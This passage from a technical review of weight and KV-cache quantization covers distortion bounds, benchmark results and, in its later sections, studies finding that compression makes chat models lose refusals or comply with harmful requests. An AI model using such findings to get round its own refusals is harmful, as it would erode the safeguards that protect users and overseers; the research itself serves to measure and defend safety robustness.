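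Near ties between the top two tokens are common enough for small errors to change which one the model picks. Between 16 and 32, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so two logits that differ by 0.05 can round to the same value. Felicio found exact ties between the top two tokens at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps, and at 6.21% in the worst case. At the smallest perturbations, these ties accounted for most of the flips.

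*Chinese Decision* (2026) compares versions of three models that choose among fixed options, using 307,900 decisions. Each model was trained with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can stay separate or be added to the main ones. Adding the adapter to the main weights would not change the model's output in exact arithmetic, but with bfloat16 weights it changed the top choice in 0.45% to 0.68% of decisions. Reducing the merged models to eight bits changed 0.81% to 1.08%, and accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points. Much of the apparent damage from 8-bit compression could therefore be close calls that almost any numerical change would flip.

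How many decisions are close depends on the questions. Khan and Tiwari compared Laya in bfloat16 with Laya in 32-bit arithmetic. The decision changed on 0.2% of questions like those in its training data and on 2.2% of public benchmark questions. The margin was below 1 for 4% of the first group and 59% of the benchmark questions. When they reran the 32-bit model with different batch sizes and orders, none of the 2,294 decisions changed, so the higher precision removed this source of variation.

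### Failures the model already had

If compression mainly changes decisions that were already close, it should make a model repeat its occasional mistakes more often instead of making new ones. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, found this pattern in agents that handle customer requests by calling software tools. They ran each agent four times on 114 tasks, with a language model playing the customer, and compared 16-bit with 4-bit weights while keeping the cache at 16 bits.

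The clearest case was Gemma-4-31B on telecom tasks. Its final score barely changed, from 66.7% to 65.4%. A repeated run shifted the mean score by about 1.5 points, which could partly be floating-point noise, but the simulated customer also sampled its replies at random. The model's calls to tools it didn't have rose from 649 to 1,646, or from 19.5% to 38.3% of its tool calls. Only about three of those 1,646 calls (0.18%) named a tool that the original model had never wrongly called.

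The score barely changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the agent usually recovered before reaching that limit. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

Compression mostly added few errors in models that rarely made the mistake to begin with. In Qwen-3.6-27B, the share of such calls was 0.38% before compression and 0.47% after. Jang and colleagues suggest that a model's error rate at full precision indicates how many of its decisions have thin margins. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a second Gemma model started at 19.3%, nearly the same rate as the first, and made only 1.05 times as many of these calls after compression. An error rate doesn't measure how confident the model is when it makes an error. If a model makes the same mistake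 by a wide margin whenever a certain situation comes up, noise will rarely change what it does there.

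## When does lower distortion go with better performance?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, an error can be large overall and still barely affect anything the model uses. Suppose an internal state has 4,096 dimensions and compression adds an error a tenth as long as the state. Later layers use the state by taking its inner products with trained directions. If the error is equally likely to point in any direction, its squared length is, on average, split evenly among 4,096 perpendicular directions. The typical error along any fixed direction is then 10% divided by √4,096, or about 0.16% of the state's length.

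The error stays small even when many directions are read at once. With 150,000 directions, roughly one for each token in a large vocabulary, the largest error is typically below 0.8% of the state's length.

This is the best case for distortion bounds. For a single key, it corresponds to the factor 1/d in TurboQuant's inner-product bound, where d is the number of dimensions. But keys usually have only 128 dimensions, so a 10% error still leaves an error of about 0.9% in the direction of a fixed query.

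### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the error spreads evenly over all directions, that it doesn't depend on the input, and that the model reads the state linearly.

Random rotation spreads the error almost evenly across directions, apart from a slight shrinkage along the vector itself. But this holds only for the rotated vector. Later layers stretch some directions more than others, so the error may be quite uneven by the time the model outputs a token.

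The assumption that compression error is independent of the input can be badly wrong. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compares real rounding errors with random noise in a model's activations, the vectors that pass between its parts. Three-bit rounding left 0.1% of the model's accuracy at induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. Gaussian noise of the same size in every channel left 68.1%. Keeping the size of each rounding error but randomizing its sign did no more harm than the Gaussian noise. Coarse rounding is probably more harmful because it turns small values into zero, so the error exactly cancels the signal, while noise of the same size obscures the signal without removing it. The gap varied by orders of magnitude depending on whether each token had its own scale, so these figures don't give a general ratio.

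Linearity accurately describes the last step, from the rescaled final state to the logits, but it describes attention less accurately because the softmax exponentiates the scores.

Even if all the assumptions hold, an error of 0.16% of the state's length may be large compared with the signal. In a 4,096-dimensional state, the component along an average direction is 1/64 of the state's length, or about 1.6%, so the error is 10% of that component, the same relative error as for the whole vector. High dimension lowers the relative error only for signals larger than this average. The error is about 3% of a signal that is 5% of the state's length, but 31% of one that is 0.5%.

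### From layer error to perplexity

*Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024), which introduced the weight quantizer HIGGS, connects the errors in single layers to the performance of the whole model. Let tₗ² be the expected squared error in the weights of layer l, divided by the squared size of those weights. If every tₗ is small enough, then on average

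perplexity after ≈ perplexity before + Σₗ αₗ·tₗ²

The constant αₗ depends on the layer but not on the quantizer, so halving a layer's squared error halves its contribution to the loss in performance, whichever quantizer is used.

In a simplified case, the size of the weight error is enough to predict the average rise in loss. Training brings the model close to a minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero, so a small weight error e raises the loss by about ½eᵀHe, where H is the matrix of curvatures. If the coordinates of e are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the average rise is half the variance times the sum of H's diagonal entries. The error's direction doesn't affect this average because the variance is the same in every direction.

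The theorem applies to errors in the weights, not the cache, and only when those errors are small. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) adds that the theorem doesn't cover the error in a layer's output on sample data, which many weight quantizers minimize. The theorem also concerns perplexity, which averages over ordinary text.

Within those limits, lower distortion seems to improve performance. Domb and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to points of a regular grid, using either a two-dimensional hexagonal grid or an eight-dimensional one. The eight-dimensional grid has rounder cells, which cut the squared error by about 11% at the same number of bits. Its perplexity was 0.53 lower at three bits, but the advantage was negligible above 4.25 bits, where rounding did little harm with either grid.

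For the cache, *RATEQUANT* (Zuo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar approximation, in which the increase in loss is a weighted sum of the distortions in each attention head's keys and values. It also reports perplexity under three quantizers. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which has a perplexity of 9.53 at full precision.

| Average bits | TurboQuant | KIVI | QuaRot |
|---|---|---|---|
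| 4.0 | 9.94 | 9.65 | 9.71 |
| 3.5 | 10.00 | 10.24 | 10.21 |
| 3.0 | 10.92 | 10.81 | 11.90 |
| 2.5 | 11.79 | 49.32 | 34.88 |

Going from three bits to four cuts TurboQuant's squared error by a factor of 3.6. If the increase in perplexity is proportional to squared error, it should fall by the same factor. The actual factor was close to this on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B (3.4 on both) and on Qwen3-32B (3.5), but it was only 2.4 and 2.1 on two smaller models, with three and four billion parameters.

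Below three bits, the perplexity increase is no longer proportional to the squared error for KIVI and QuaRot. At an average of 2.5 bits, about half the heads use two bits and half use three. According to the error curves that Zuo and colleagues fitted, this should roughly triple the squared error compared with using three bits everywhere. But the perplexity increase grew 31-fold for KIVI and 11-fold for QuaRot. It grew only 1.6-fold for TurboQuant, so TurboQuant's low distortion helps most at the lowest bit widths.

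At four bits, TurboQuant has the highest perplexity of the three, although it is the one with a near-optimal bound. This may be partly because KIVI uses more than its nominal four bits. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) calculates that 4-bit KIVI takes about 5.0 bits per coordinate, counting the scales it stores.

### TurboQuant's own benchmarks

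Zandieh and colleagues tested TurboQuant on two kinds of long-text task. One was the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one sentence hidden in a long document. They gave Llama 3.1 8B documents of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens and limited each method to a quarter of the full cache's memory. With TurboQuant, the model's recall was identical to that of the uncompressed model. SnapKV and PyramidKV, which discard tokens, did worse, and so did KIVI.

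The other benchmark, LongBench, combines question answering, summarization, code completion and other tasks.

| Model | Cache | Bits | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Uncompressed | 16 | 50.06 |
| | TurboQuant | 3.5 | 50.06 |
| | TurboQuant | 2.5 | 49.44 |
| | PolarQuant | 3.9 | 49.78 |
| | KIVI | 5 | 50.16 |
| | KIVI | 3 | 48.50 |
| Ministral 7B | Uncompressed | 16 | 49.89 |
| | TurboQuant | 2.5 | 49.62 |

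Zandieh and colleagues conclude from these results that compressing to 3.5 bits leaves quality unchanged and that 2.5 bits reduces it only slightly. The comparison puts TurboQuant at a slight disadvantage, because KIVI and PolarQuant leave newly generated tokens uncompressed. The "2.5-bit" setting also seems to average only 2.25 bits, since it gives 32 outlier channels three bits each and the other 96 two bits each.

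At that setting, Llama's summarization score fell from 26.55 to 24.80, almost three times the drop in the average score, while the score on synthetic tasks rose slightly.

Zandieh and colleagues attribute the needle results to theoretical guarantees. But KIVI, which has no such guarantee, matched the uncompressed model on LongBench with five bits. Finding one needle is also an easy test. At four bits, nearly every method tried in *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization* scored close to 100. Scores differed more when the model had to retrieve several values at once. The paper's own quantizer, at about 4.1 bits per coordinate, scored 80.4, 98.1 and 94.9 on three model sizes, while a version of KIVI using about the same memory scored 86.4, 99.3 and 98.3.

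### Tests in a serving system

In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques tested the method in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. They chose harder conditions than Zandieh and colleagues did: four models with 30 billion to over 200 billion parameters, retrieval from texts of up to 256,000 tokens, and mathematics, science and coding problems that need long chains of reasoning.

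At four bits, the models kept most of their performance. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 42.3% on long-text retrieval, compared with 45.8% at 16 bits. The reasoning version of the same model kept 96% of its accuracy on the reasoning benchmarks.

With three bits for both keys and values, retrieval fell to 31.2%, and most of the loss came at 128,000 tokens and above. The reasoning model lost about 20 points on the harder benchmarks but only about four on MATH500, an easier math benchmark. MiniMax-M2.7, the largest model, lost up to eight points. Giving the values a fourth bit barely helped, which fits the finding that keys are usually more sensitive than values.

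Kurtić and colleagues interpret the losses on long texts as a sign that errors accumulate with length. They may be right, but performance could also fall if the error in each key stayed the same, because a longer text has more irrelevant tokens to draw attention away from the right one.

These runs used more memory than their nominal bit-widths suggest, because vLLM's TurboQuant setting keeps the first two and last two layers at 16 bits. In a model with 48 layers, a "3-bit" cache averages 4.1 bits per number. *FlagRot* (2026) reports 4.9 to 7.1 bits for the setting it tested, depending on the model. The large losses therefore occurred at more bits per number than the 3.5 that Zandieh and colleagues found harmless. The models, tasks and treatment of outlier channels differ, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but "quality neutrality" at 3.5 bits does not carry over to long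 reasoning in vLLM.

Other tests support this. Zuo and colleagues found that four-bit TurboQuant lowered the average score on several short multiple-choice benchmarks by about three points for each of four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 58.2% to 54.1%. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) also describes TurboQuant as less robust than another quantization method in its comparison.

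Eight bits are not always enough to preserve accuracy either. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that a cache in FP8, an 8-bit format, breaks reasoning models of the Qwen2 family. The damage came from the first layer, and leaving that layer uncompressed restored accuracy. In contrast, Kurtić and colleagues recommend FP8 as the default because their models lost almost no accuracy with it, and the survey *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calls 8-bit storage "free".

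The same paper describes a bug that no distortion bound could rule out. When vLLM processed a request with cached text alongside a longer new prompt, its TurboQuant code sometimes skipped the cached keys and values. The model then gave wrong answers without any error message.

### How few bits are enough?

The bit-width at which performance breaks down depends on the quantizer, and it keeps falling. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* summarizes the usual pattern, in which performance drops little at four bits if the method handles outliers but collapses with simple rounding to two bits. Several methods from 2026 do much better at two bits, mostly by reducing distortion.

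*SealKV* (Balın, 2026) waits until a block of tokens is complete and then compresses it as a whole. It uses trellis coding, in which the rounding values available for one number depend on the numbers before it. This gives lower distortion than rounding each number separately with the same number of bits. Balın describes the result as "effectively lossless" at three bits and above. At two bits, it loses 0.37 points on Qwen3-14B in the best case, but it typically loses more.

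Before rounding, SealKV also subtracts an offset that neighboring tokens share in each channel, much as TurboQuantDC subtracts each head's average key. Adding this step to three older quantizers raised their retrieval scores on GPT-OSS-120B by up to 32 points, although it doesn't change relative distortion bounds.

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D-Quant*, save bits by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones, since most coordinates lie near zero after rotation. They report nearly full performance at 2.26 bits.

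In Domb and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of bias correction mattered only below about 2.5 bits. At 1.7 bits, even their best setting raised perplexity by 26.9%.

### Spending bits where they matter

These methods all try to reduce the error. Another approach is to keep the number of bits fixed and move the error to where it does less harm.

Zuo and colleagues compared ways of dividing bits among the attention heads of Qwen3-8B, keeping the average at 3.5 bits and using TurboQuant as the quantizer throughout. Giving every head about the same number of bits produced a perplexity of 10.00. Weighting each head by the squared gradient of the loss, which measures how much small changes in the head's keys and values affect the model's predictions, lowered perplexity to 9.72. Weighting heads by the size of their queries and values gave 10.79, worse than the near-even split, because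 it assigned too many bits to the late layers.

Each additional bit removes less error than the one before, so dividing the bits equally gives the lowest total relative distortion. The gradient-based division must therefore have had more total distortion than the equal one, yet it had better perplexity. Distortion predicted performance well when Zuo and colleagues changed only the number of bits, but it gives the wrong order for these two divisions.

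Their theory is not exact either. The spread in sensitivity between heads implies that the best division should remove about half of the damage, but on average it removed 51% at 2.5 bits and 76% at 4 bits. They also measured sensitivity on WikiText-2, the same collection of Wikipedia articles they used to test perplexity, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

Other quantizers use objectives that account for how the model uses a vector. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *SQuat*, find the subspace that the queries span and push the key errors into directions perpendicular to it, where they can't change the attention scores. *Spend Bits Where Queries Look* (2026) minimizes the error in attention products instead of the error in the stored vectors, and reports that this recovers accuracy on long texts at two bits. Unlike rotations, its transforms deliberately preserve some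 directions better than others.

*FlagRot* compares methods at the model's output, using the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities. On 12 models, its selective rotation at 4.5 bits had a divergence 29% to 73% lower than vLLM's TurboQuant setting, which used more bits.

A compressed model can do well on average and still lose a lot of accuracy on particular tasks. *LoopKV* (2026) compresses the cache of Ouro-1.4B, a looped transformer, partly by letting passes through the same layers share keys and values. On a set of tasks with 32,000-token texts, the average score of the most compressed version changed by no more than statistical noise, but its accuracy at variable tracking, which requires following a chain of assignments through the text, fell by 21.2 points.

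Output-aware methods can make this problem worse, because they preserve what most affects the output on the text used to tune them. The gradients in *RATEQUANT* come from 16 passages of Wikipedia, and an attention head that matters only when someone asks for help with a crime would look unimportant in those passages. TurboQuant, by contrast, treats all directions alike. In either case, perplexity would be a poor way to detect the damage. When Xu and colleagues compressed the cache of Mistral-7B, the model lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

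## Does the size of an error determine its effect on refusals?

A bound on squared error limits an error's length but not its direction, and errors of the same length can affect refusals differently depending on their direction. Suppose compression adds a small error e to a model's weights. Let the refusal margin be how much higher the model scores refusing than complying, and let g be the gradient of that margin with respect to the weights. To first order, the error changes the margin by g·e. An error that points along g raises the margin by ‖g‖·‖e‖, an error of the same length in the opposite direction lowers it by as much, and a perpendicular error leaves it unchanged. With n weights, a random error typically moves the margin by only ‖g‖·‖e‖/√n, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it.

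If this is roughly right, reversing the sign of a real rounding error should reverse its effect on refusals. If refusal is just fragile, any disturbance of that size should weaken it, so the reversed error should do as much harm as the original. Kaya tested these predictions.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya made 4-bit copies of three chat models, rounding the weights in groups of 64, and gave each original and its copy the same prompts. In one setting, the models received 562 harmful requests, each with the beginning of a compliant reply to continue. In the other, they received 400 requests worded to get around refusals and wrote their replies from the start. A larger language model judged whether each reply complied with the request. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data they covered.

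The table gives the change in the share of compliant replies, in percentage points.

| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Model begins the reply | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the disguised requests, down from 45.0%.

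Llama's copy also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the same disguised style, up from 9.5%, so it did not become better at recognizing harm. Its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed.

Kaya chose the Llama test after seeing a large drop on 200 other prompts, and choosing a test this way tends to exaggerate effects. Qwen3-4B's compliance had risen by 10.0 points on those earlier prompts but rose by only 3.8 on the new ones. Llama's drop shrank less, from 14.5 points to 10.3.

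For Qwen2.5-3B, human labels gave a shift of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4), much larger than the automatic judge's. Most replies reached the 128-token limit. The human labels counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to comply, while the judge tended to require the harmful content itself. Both methods found a shift in the same direction, but the 19.4-point estimate is fragile because most of it comes from a small sample. Kaya, the only annotator, labeled all 101 pairs in which the judge had rated the two replies differently, and these contribute about 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs in which the judge had rated both replies the same. Half of those 50 represented 393 prompts, so a single pair could move the estimate by 2.8 points.

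### Why 8-bit copies change labels but not the rate

The 8-bit copies described at the start flipped up to a tenth of the judged labels while barely changing the overall rate. Kaya attributes this to greedy decoding near the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny error changes an early token, the rest of the reply follows from that token, and the label can change in either direction.

In the 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, about 54 of 562 labels changed, roughly 29 toward harmful and 25 away from it, so the changes nearly canceled. In the 4-bit copy, 101 changed, 68 toward harmful and 33 away. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, the difference between the two directions would have a standard deviation of about 7 for 54 changes and 10 for 101. Chance could therefore easily explain the 8-bit copy's difference of about 4, but it is unlikely to explain the 4-bit copy's difference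 of 35.

This cancellation requires roughly equal numbers of replies just on either side of the boundary. If nearly all the replies near the boundary were refusals, errors with no preferred direction would raise compliance, as in the earlier example with 950 refusals in 1,000.

Random sampling also changes many labels. When Kaya sampled replies instead of decoding greedily, two runs of the original Llama got different labels on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy got different labels on 19.4%. In that setting, where Llama had to continue a reply, its 4-bit copy behaved much like another sample of the original. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%.

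### Different errors of the same size

To separate the size of the rounding error from its pattern, Kaya built altered models using the error E in each weight matrix W. One has the weights W − E, which reverses the sign of every error. Three shuffle the errors within each group of 64 weights, three replace them with Gaussian noise of the same size in each row, one halves them, and one doubles them. Kaya ran the full set only in the two cases that had shown a shift. For Qwen3-4B continuing a reply, Kaya tried the reversed error, two shuffled errors and one Gaussian error, and all four stayed within 1.1 points of the original.

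| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B begins the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Error shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random errors have an average effect of +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama, neither significantly different from zero. Reversing the real error reverses the sign of the estimated effect in both models. Neither reversed model differs significantly from its original, but each clearly differs from the real 4-bit copy.

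Averaging the real and reversed results isolates the effect that doesn't depend on the sign of the error. For Llama this is (−10.3 + 3.7)/2, or −3.3 points, and for Qwen2.5-3B it is +1.6. The rest, 7.0 points for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen2.5-3B, changes sign with the error, as expected from the linear argument. So disturbing Llama's weights may generally make it refuse somewhat more, but most of its shift depends on the particular error.

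Kaya calls both shifts specific to the rounding error. With so few random errors, the evidence for this is weaker than the confidence intervals suggest, because they account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random errors. Llama's six random results have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and the real copy lies only 1.8 standard deviations from their mean, so another random error of the same size could plausibly move Llama as far. In Qwen2.5-3B the gap is 2.8 standard deviations. The rounding error may simply be one draw from many possible errors. In either case, the size of the error isn't enough to predict even the direction of the change.

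The size of an error still matters when its pattern stays the same. In both models, the shift in compliance grew roughly in proportion to the error. Halving the error cuts the squared error to a quarter, the same reduction that TurboQuant's bound gives for one extra bit per coordinate. But with the error halved, Llama's compliance still fell by 5.8 points, compared with 10.3 points at the original size.

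Kaya measured how well each copy predicted the original's own replies to harmless prompts. The average log-likelihood per token fell by only 0.005 with half the error, 0.038 with the real error and 0.224 with twice the error. From half to full size, this loss grew more than sevenfold, while the shift in compliance nearly doubled. This resembles the earlier contrast between margins, which move in proportion to a small error, and KL divergence, which grows with the square of the error. As errors get smaller, the loss in likelihood therefore shrinks faster than the change in refusals.

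The effects of other 4-bit methods also didn't follow the order of their error sizes. The floating-point format MXFP4, with a relative weight error of 11.8% compared with about 9.4% for the default method, lowered Llama's compliance by 16.0 points but Qwen2.5-3B's by only 0.7. AWQ, which uses sample data to decide how to scale the weights before rounding, reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8) but not Llama's (+1.0). The Q4_K_M format of the program llama.cpp shifted neither model significantly, though it takes slightly more memory, at 5.0 bits per weight compared with the default's 4.5.

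These tests used three models with three to four billion parameters each, and one greedy reply per prompt. The judge was a 4-bit model from the same family as one of the models it judged. The tests are good evidence that equal-sized errors can have opposite effects, but they don't show how often this happens in large models.

### Movement along the refusal direction

Movement along the refusal direction might predict changes in refusals that total error size doesn't. Kaya measured this movement in each altered model's internal state just before the first generated token. In Qwen2.5-3B, the state moved by −0.80 (away from refusal) in the 4-bit copy and by +0.13 (toward refusal) in the reversed copy. In Llama, it moved by +0.13 in the 4-bit copy and by −0.13 in the reversed copy. All four signs match the changes in behavior.

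Across all the altered models, though, this movement predicted compliance poorly. One of the Gaussian errors moved Qwen2.5-3B's state by −0.66 and MXFP4 moved it by −0.61, but neither made the model significantly more compliant. When Qwen2.5-3B began its own replies, the 4-bit MXFP4 copy moved further, by −1.42, again without a significant change in compliance. Doubling Llama's error produced the largest rise in refusals, even though the state moved away from refusal by 0.33. The correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44 over 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, which was not significant, and −0.54 over 14 versions of Llama, which was barely significant.

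One possible reason is that, as described earlier, more than one direction can control refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also finds several directions that work about equally well, so measuring movement along one can miss movement along another. The later layers also have rounded weights, so they may respond differently to the same internal state. As with any other error, movement along the refusal direction changes a decision only if the margin was small enough.

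### The same pattern in a harmless preference

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found an even larger difference between two errors of nearly equal size. They told one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas and had it write lists of numbers, then trained other copies on those lists, which never mentioned pandas. The trained copies named the panda as their favorite animal with a probability of 53% to 56%, compared with about 17% for control models. Researchers call this transfer of a trait through unrelated data subliminal learning.

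They then rounded the weights to four bits with two standard methods, HQQ and NF4, whose errors differed in size by only about 4%. HQQ raised the panda probability to 61–67%, and NF4 lowered it to 28–30%. The controls stayed near 17% with both.

Masud and Shefa measured the strength of the preference as the gap between trained and control models, divided by the same gap at 16 bits, so a value of 1 means no change. For comparison, they trained other copies on ordinary text that mentioned pandas and stopped training when the preference was about equally strong.

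| 4-bit error | Learned from numbers | Learned from text about pandas |
|---|---|---|
| HQQ | 1.23–1.30 | 0.99–1.02 |
| NF4 | 0.27–0.30 | 0.98–1.04 |
| HQQ's error shuffled four ways, output layer included | 0.22–1.58 | 0.64–1.02 |

Shuffling the same error values among the weights in each group of 64 either strengthened the preference by half or removed most of it.

The preference learned from text was much more stable. Developers train refusals on explicit examples too, so refusals might be closer to the stable case. But the copies trained on text needed only 9 training steps, compared with 342 for the others, so their weights had also changed less. Masud and Shefa can't separate the effect of the training data from that of the size of the weight change.

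Internal measurements again did not predict behavior. Both quantizers preserved more than 99% of the weight change from training, measured along its original direction. The direction that training added to the model's internal state also kept most of its strength under both HQQ, which strengthened the preference, and random noise, which weakened it. Rounding only the output layer to three bits lowered the panda probability to 41–42%, even though training had not changed that layer. The rest of the model computed the preference exactly as before, so the drop came entirely from how the output layer converted it into words.

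Gong, Liu and colleagues had earlier compared rounding with artificial errors of equal size in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024). They added errors as large as those from 8-bit rounding to both weights and activations, then measured how well models predicted the last word of a passage. The artificial errors did about as much harm as rounding in BLOOM models, but much more in LLaMA models. Whether the errors came from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution hardly mattered, but their placement did. Putting the largest errors on the smallest values almost destroyed performance, while putting them on the largest values did the least harm.

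### Equal-sized errors in the internal state

In early 2024, Wes Gurnee found that errors from sparse autoencoders changed GPT-2's next-token probabilities far more than random errors of the same length. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. The rebuilt activations differ somewhat from the originals, so substituting them adds an error, much as compression does.

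Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment on about two million tokens and confirmed the gap. They then tried random errors that reflected how real internal states vary, which is much more in some directions than in others. To get the error directions, they drew pairs of random vectors with the same covariance as real states and took the difference within each pair. These errors changed the output about as much as the autoencoder's errors did in layer 6, though the match varied across layers. Most of the gap therefore came from the original comparison, which used random errors that were equally likely to point in any direction. Such errors fall mostly in directions the model barely uses, so they change the output unusually little for their size.

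Other autoencoders, trained to preserve the model's output instead of its internal state, have larger reconstruction errors but change the output less. Lee and Heimersheim lengthened these errors step by step. The KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two real states in that layer are about 82 apart on average.

Autoencoder errors also depend on the input. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original state can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Still, the rebuilt states mostly work like real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved states gradually toward a target and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. The average was step 41.5 for rebuilt targets, 41.1 for real ones and 52.5 for random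 ones.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders on one Gemma model. It measures how well the effects of changing single dictionary directions predict the effect of changing several together. The correlation between reconstruction error and the error in these predictions was close to zero, ranging from −0.11 to 0.03.

None of this work measured refusals, and autoencoders are not quantizers. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* found that unrotated 3-bit rounding damaged pattern copying far more than noise of the same size, but its results with rotation are more favorable to distortion bounds. With rotation and four bits, noise of the same size as the rounding error caused 81% to 121% as much of this damage as the error itself across five models. For retrieval from the prompt, the range was 59%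 to 111% in the four models with full rotation. Rotation makes rounding errors more like random noise, so their size becomes a better guide to the average damage.

The size of an error is still not a complete guide to its effect. Llama-3.2-3B answered 777 factual questions correctly before compression. With rotated 4-bit activations it got 227 of them wrong, but with Gaussian noise of the same power it got 506 wrong, at almost the same perplexity. The two errors had the same total size but different distributions over the coordinates.

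### Noise and refusals

Several studies report that random noise weakens refusals, which seems to conflict with Kaya's near-zero averages. Kaya cites Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025), who added noise to activations and found that safety behavior deteriorated. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, report the same for noise in either weights or activations. They measure how fragile a model with weights θ is by the average increase in its safety loss f, which is low when the model behaves safely:

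E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

Here v is standard Gaussian noise and ρ sets its size. For small ρ, the linear effects cancel on average because v and −v are equally likely, and doubling the noise roughly quadruples the remaining average effect. Small random errors can therefore make individual models safer or less safe with little average effect, while larger ones weaken safety on average. Kaya points out that neither study matched its noise to a quantizer's error, so their noise may just have been larger. Kaya also cites a 2024 study by Peng and colleagues, in which random changes to the weights, up to a certain size, preserved average safety.

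Liu and colleagues propose reducing this fragility with a short extra stage of training after ordinary safety training. They add random noise to the weights, measure the loss, and adjust the model so that the noise raises the loss less. They report that a few steps make safety behavior more robust. This should reduce the average harm from noise, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular rounding error.

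A noise model that matches the size of the rounding error can mispredict even how many decisions will flip, not just in which direction. Kaya describes a comparison by Razan and Shivam (2026) in which real 4-bit rounding flipped more refusals than a noise model predicted, mostly those with the smallest margins. *The Vulnerability Window* found a similar failure when language models judged other models' replies. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, the Gaussian formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including some with margins three to five times the standard deviation of the noise.

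Most of the evidence on refusals comes from rounded weights, and a compressed cache may behave differently. The error in the weights is the same for every prompt, so it can push many refusal margins in the same direction. If cache errors are unrelated from one prompt to the next, they should flip decisions in both directions, as the 8-bit copies did, and leave the refusal rate nearly unchanged. But some cache errors are systematic, such as the shrinkage of inner products in plain TurboQuant or the coarse scale that an outlier channel imposes on its neighbors, and those could shift the refusal rate too.

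## Does compressing the cache make models stop refusing?

Rounding the cache coarsely enough makes chat models stop refusing, but the number of bits at which this happens varies widely between models. Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and compared each model's replies with and without cache compression. At four bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 0.8% of its refusals, Mistral-7B 15.2% and Qwen-2.5-7B 90.3%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at three bits and 91.8% at two. These percentages include several kinds of failure, and in only some of them does the model still work normally but behave less safely.

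### How the study counted lost refusals

In each layer, Xu and colleagues rounded every token's keys and values to evenly spaced levels and converted them back before computing attention. All the channels of a token's key shared one scale. The 1,894 prompts came from five sets: 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, 320 from HarmBench, 63 prompts written for the study, 541 formatting tasks from IFEval, and 450 prompts from XSTest, 250 of which are safe but sound dangerous. The models used greedy decoding.

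The main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that become compliance:

refusals that turn into compliance / all refusals by the original model

It ignores changes in the other direction.

WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter classifier, labeled each reply as a refusal or not. A second classifier gave the same label on 93% of 200 replies. Two people also labeled 200 replies without knowing which model had written them or whether its cache was compressed. They agreed with each other on 95%, and WildGuard's labels matched their final ones on 94%.

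Xu and colleagues add that human labels change the loss rates by at most 0.3 percentage points in the four cases they recomputed. This check is limited because the recomputed rates must still rely mostly on WildGuard's labels. One of those rates is 1.0%, which requires about 100 refusals from a single model, but the human-labeled sample contained at most 100 pairs of replies from four models.

### Refusals that change places

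The table shows AdvBench results for some of the models.

| Model | Bits | Requests refused, before → after | Original refusals lost | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4 | 93.1% → 94.4% | 0.8% | 6.43 → 7.18 |
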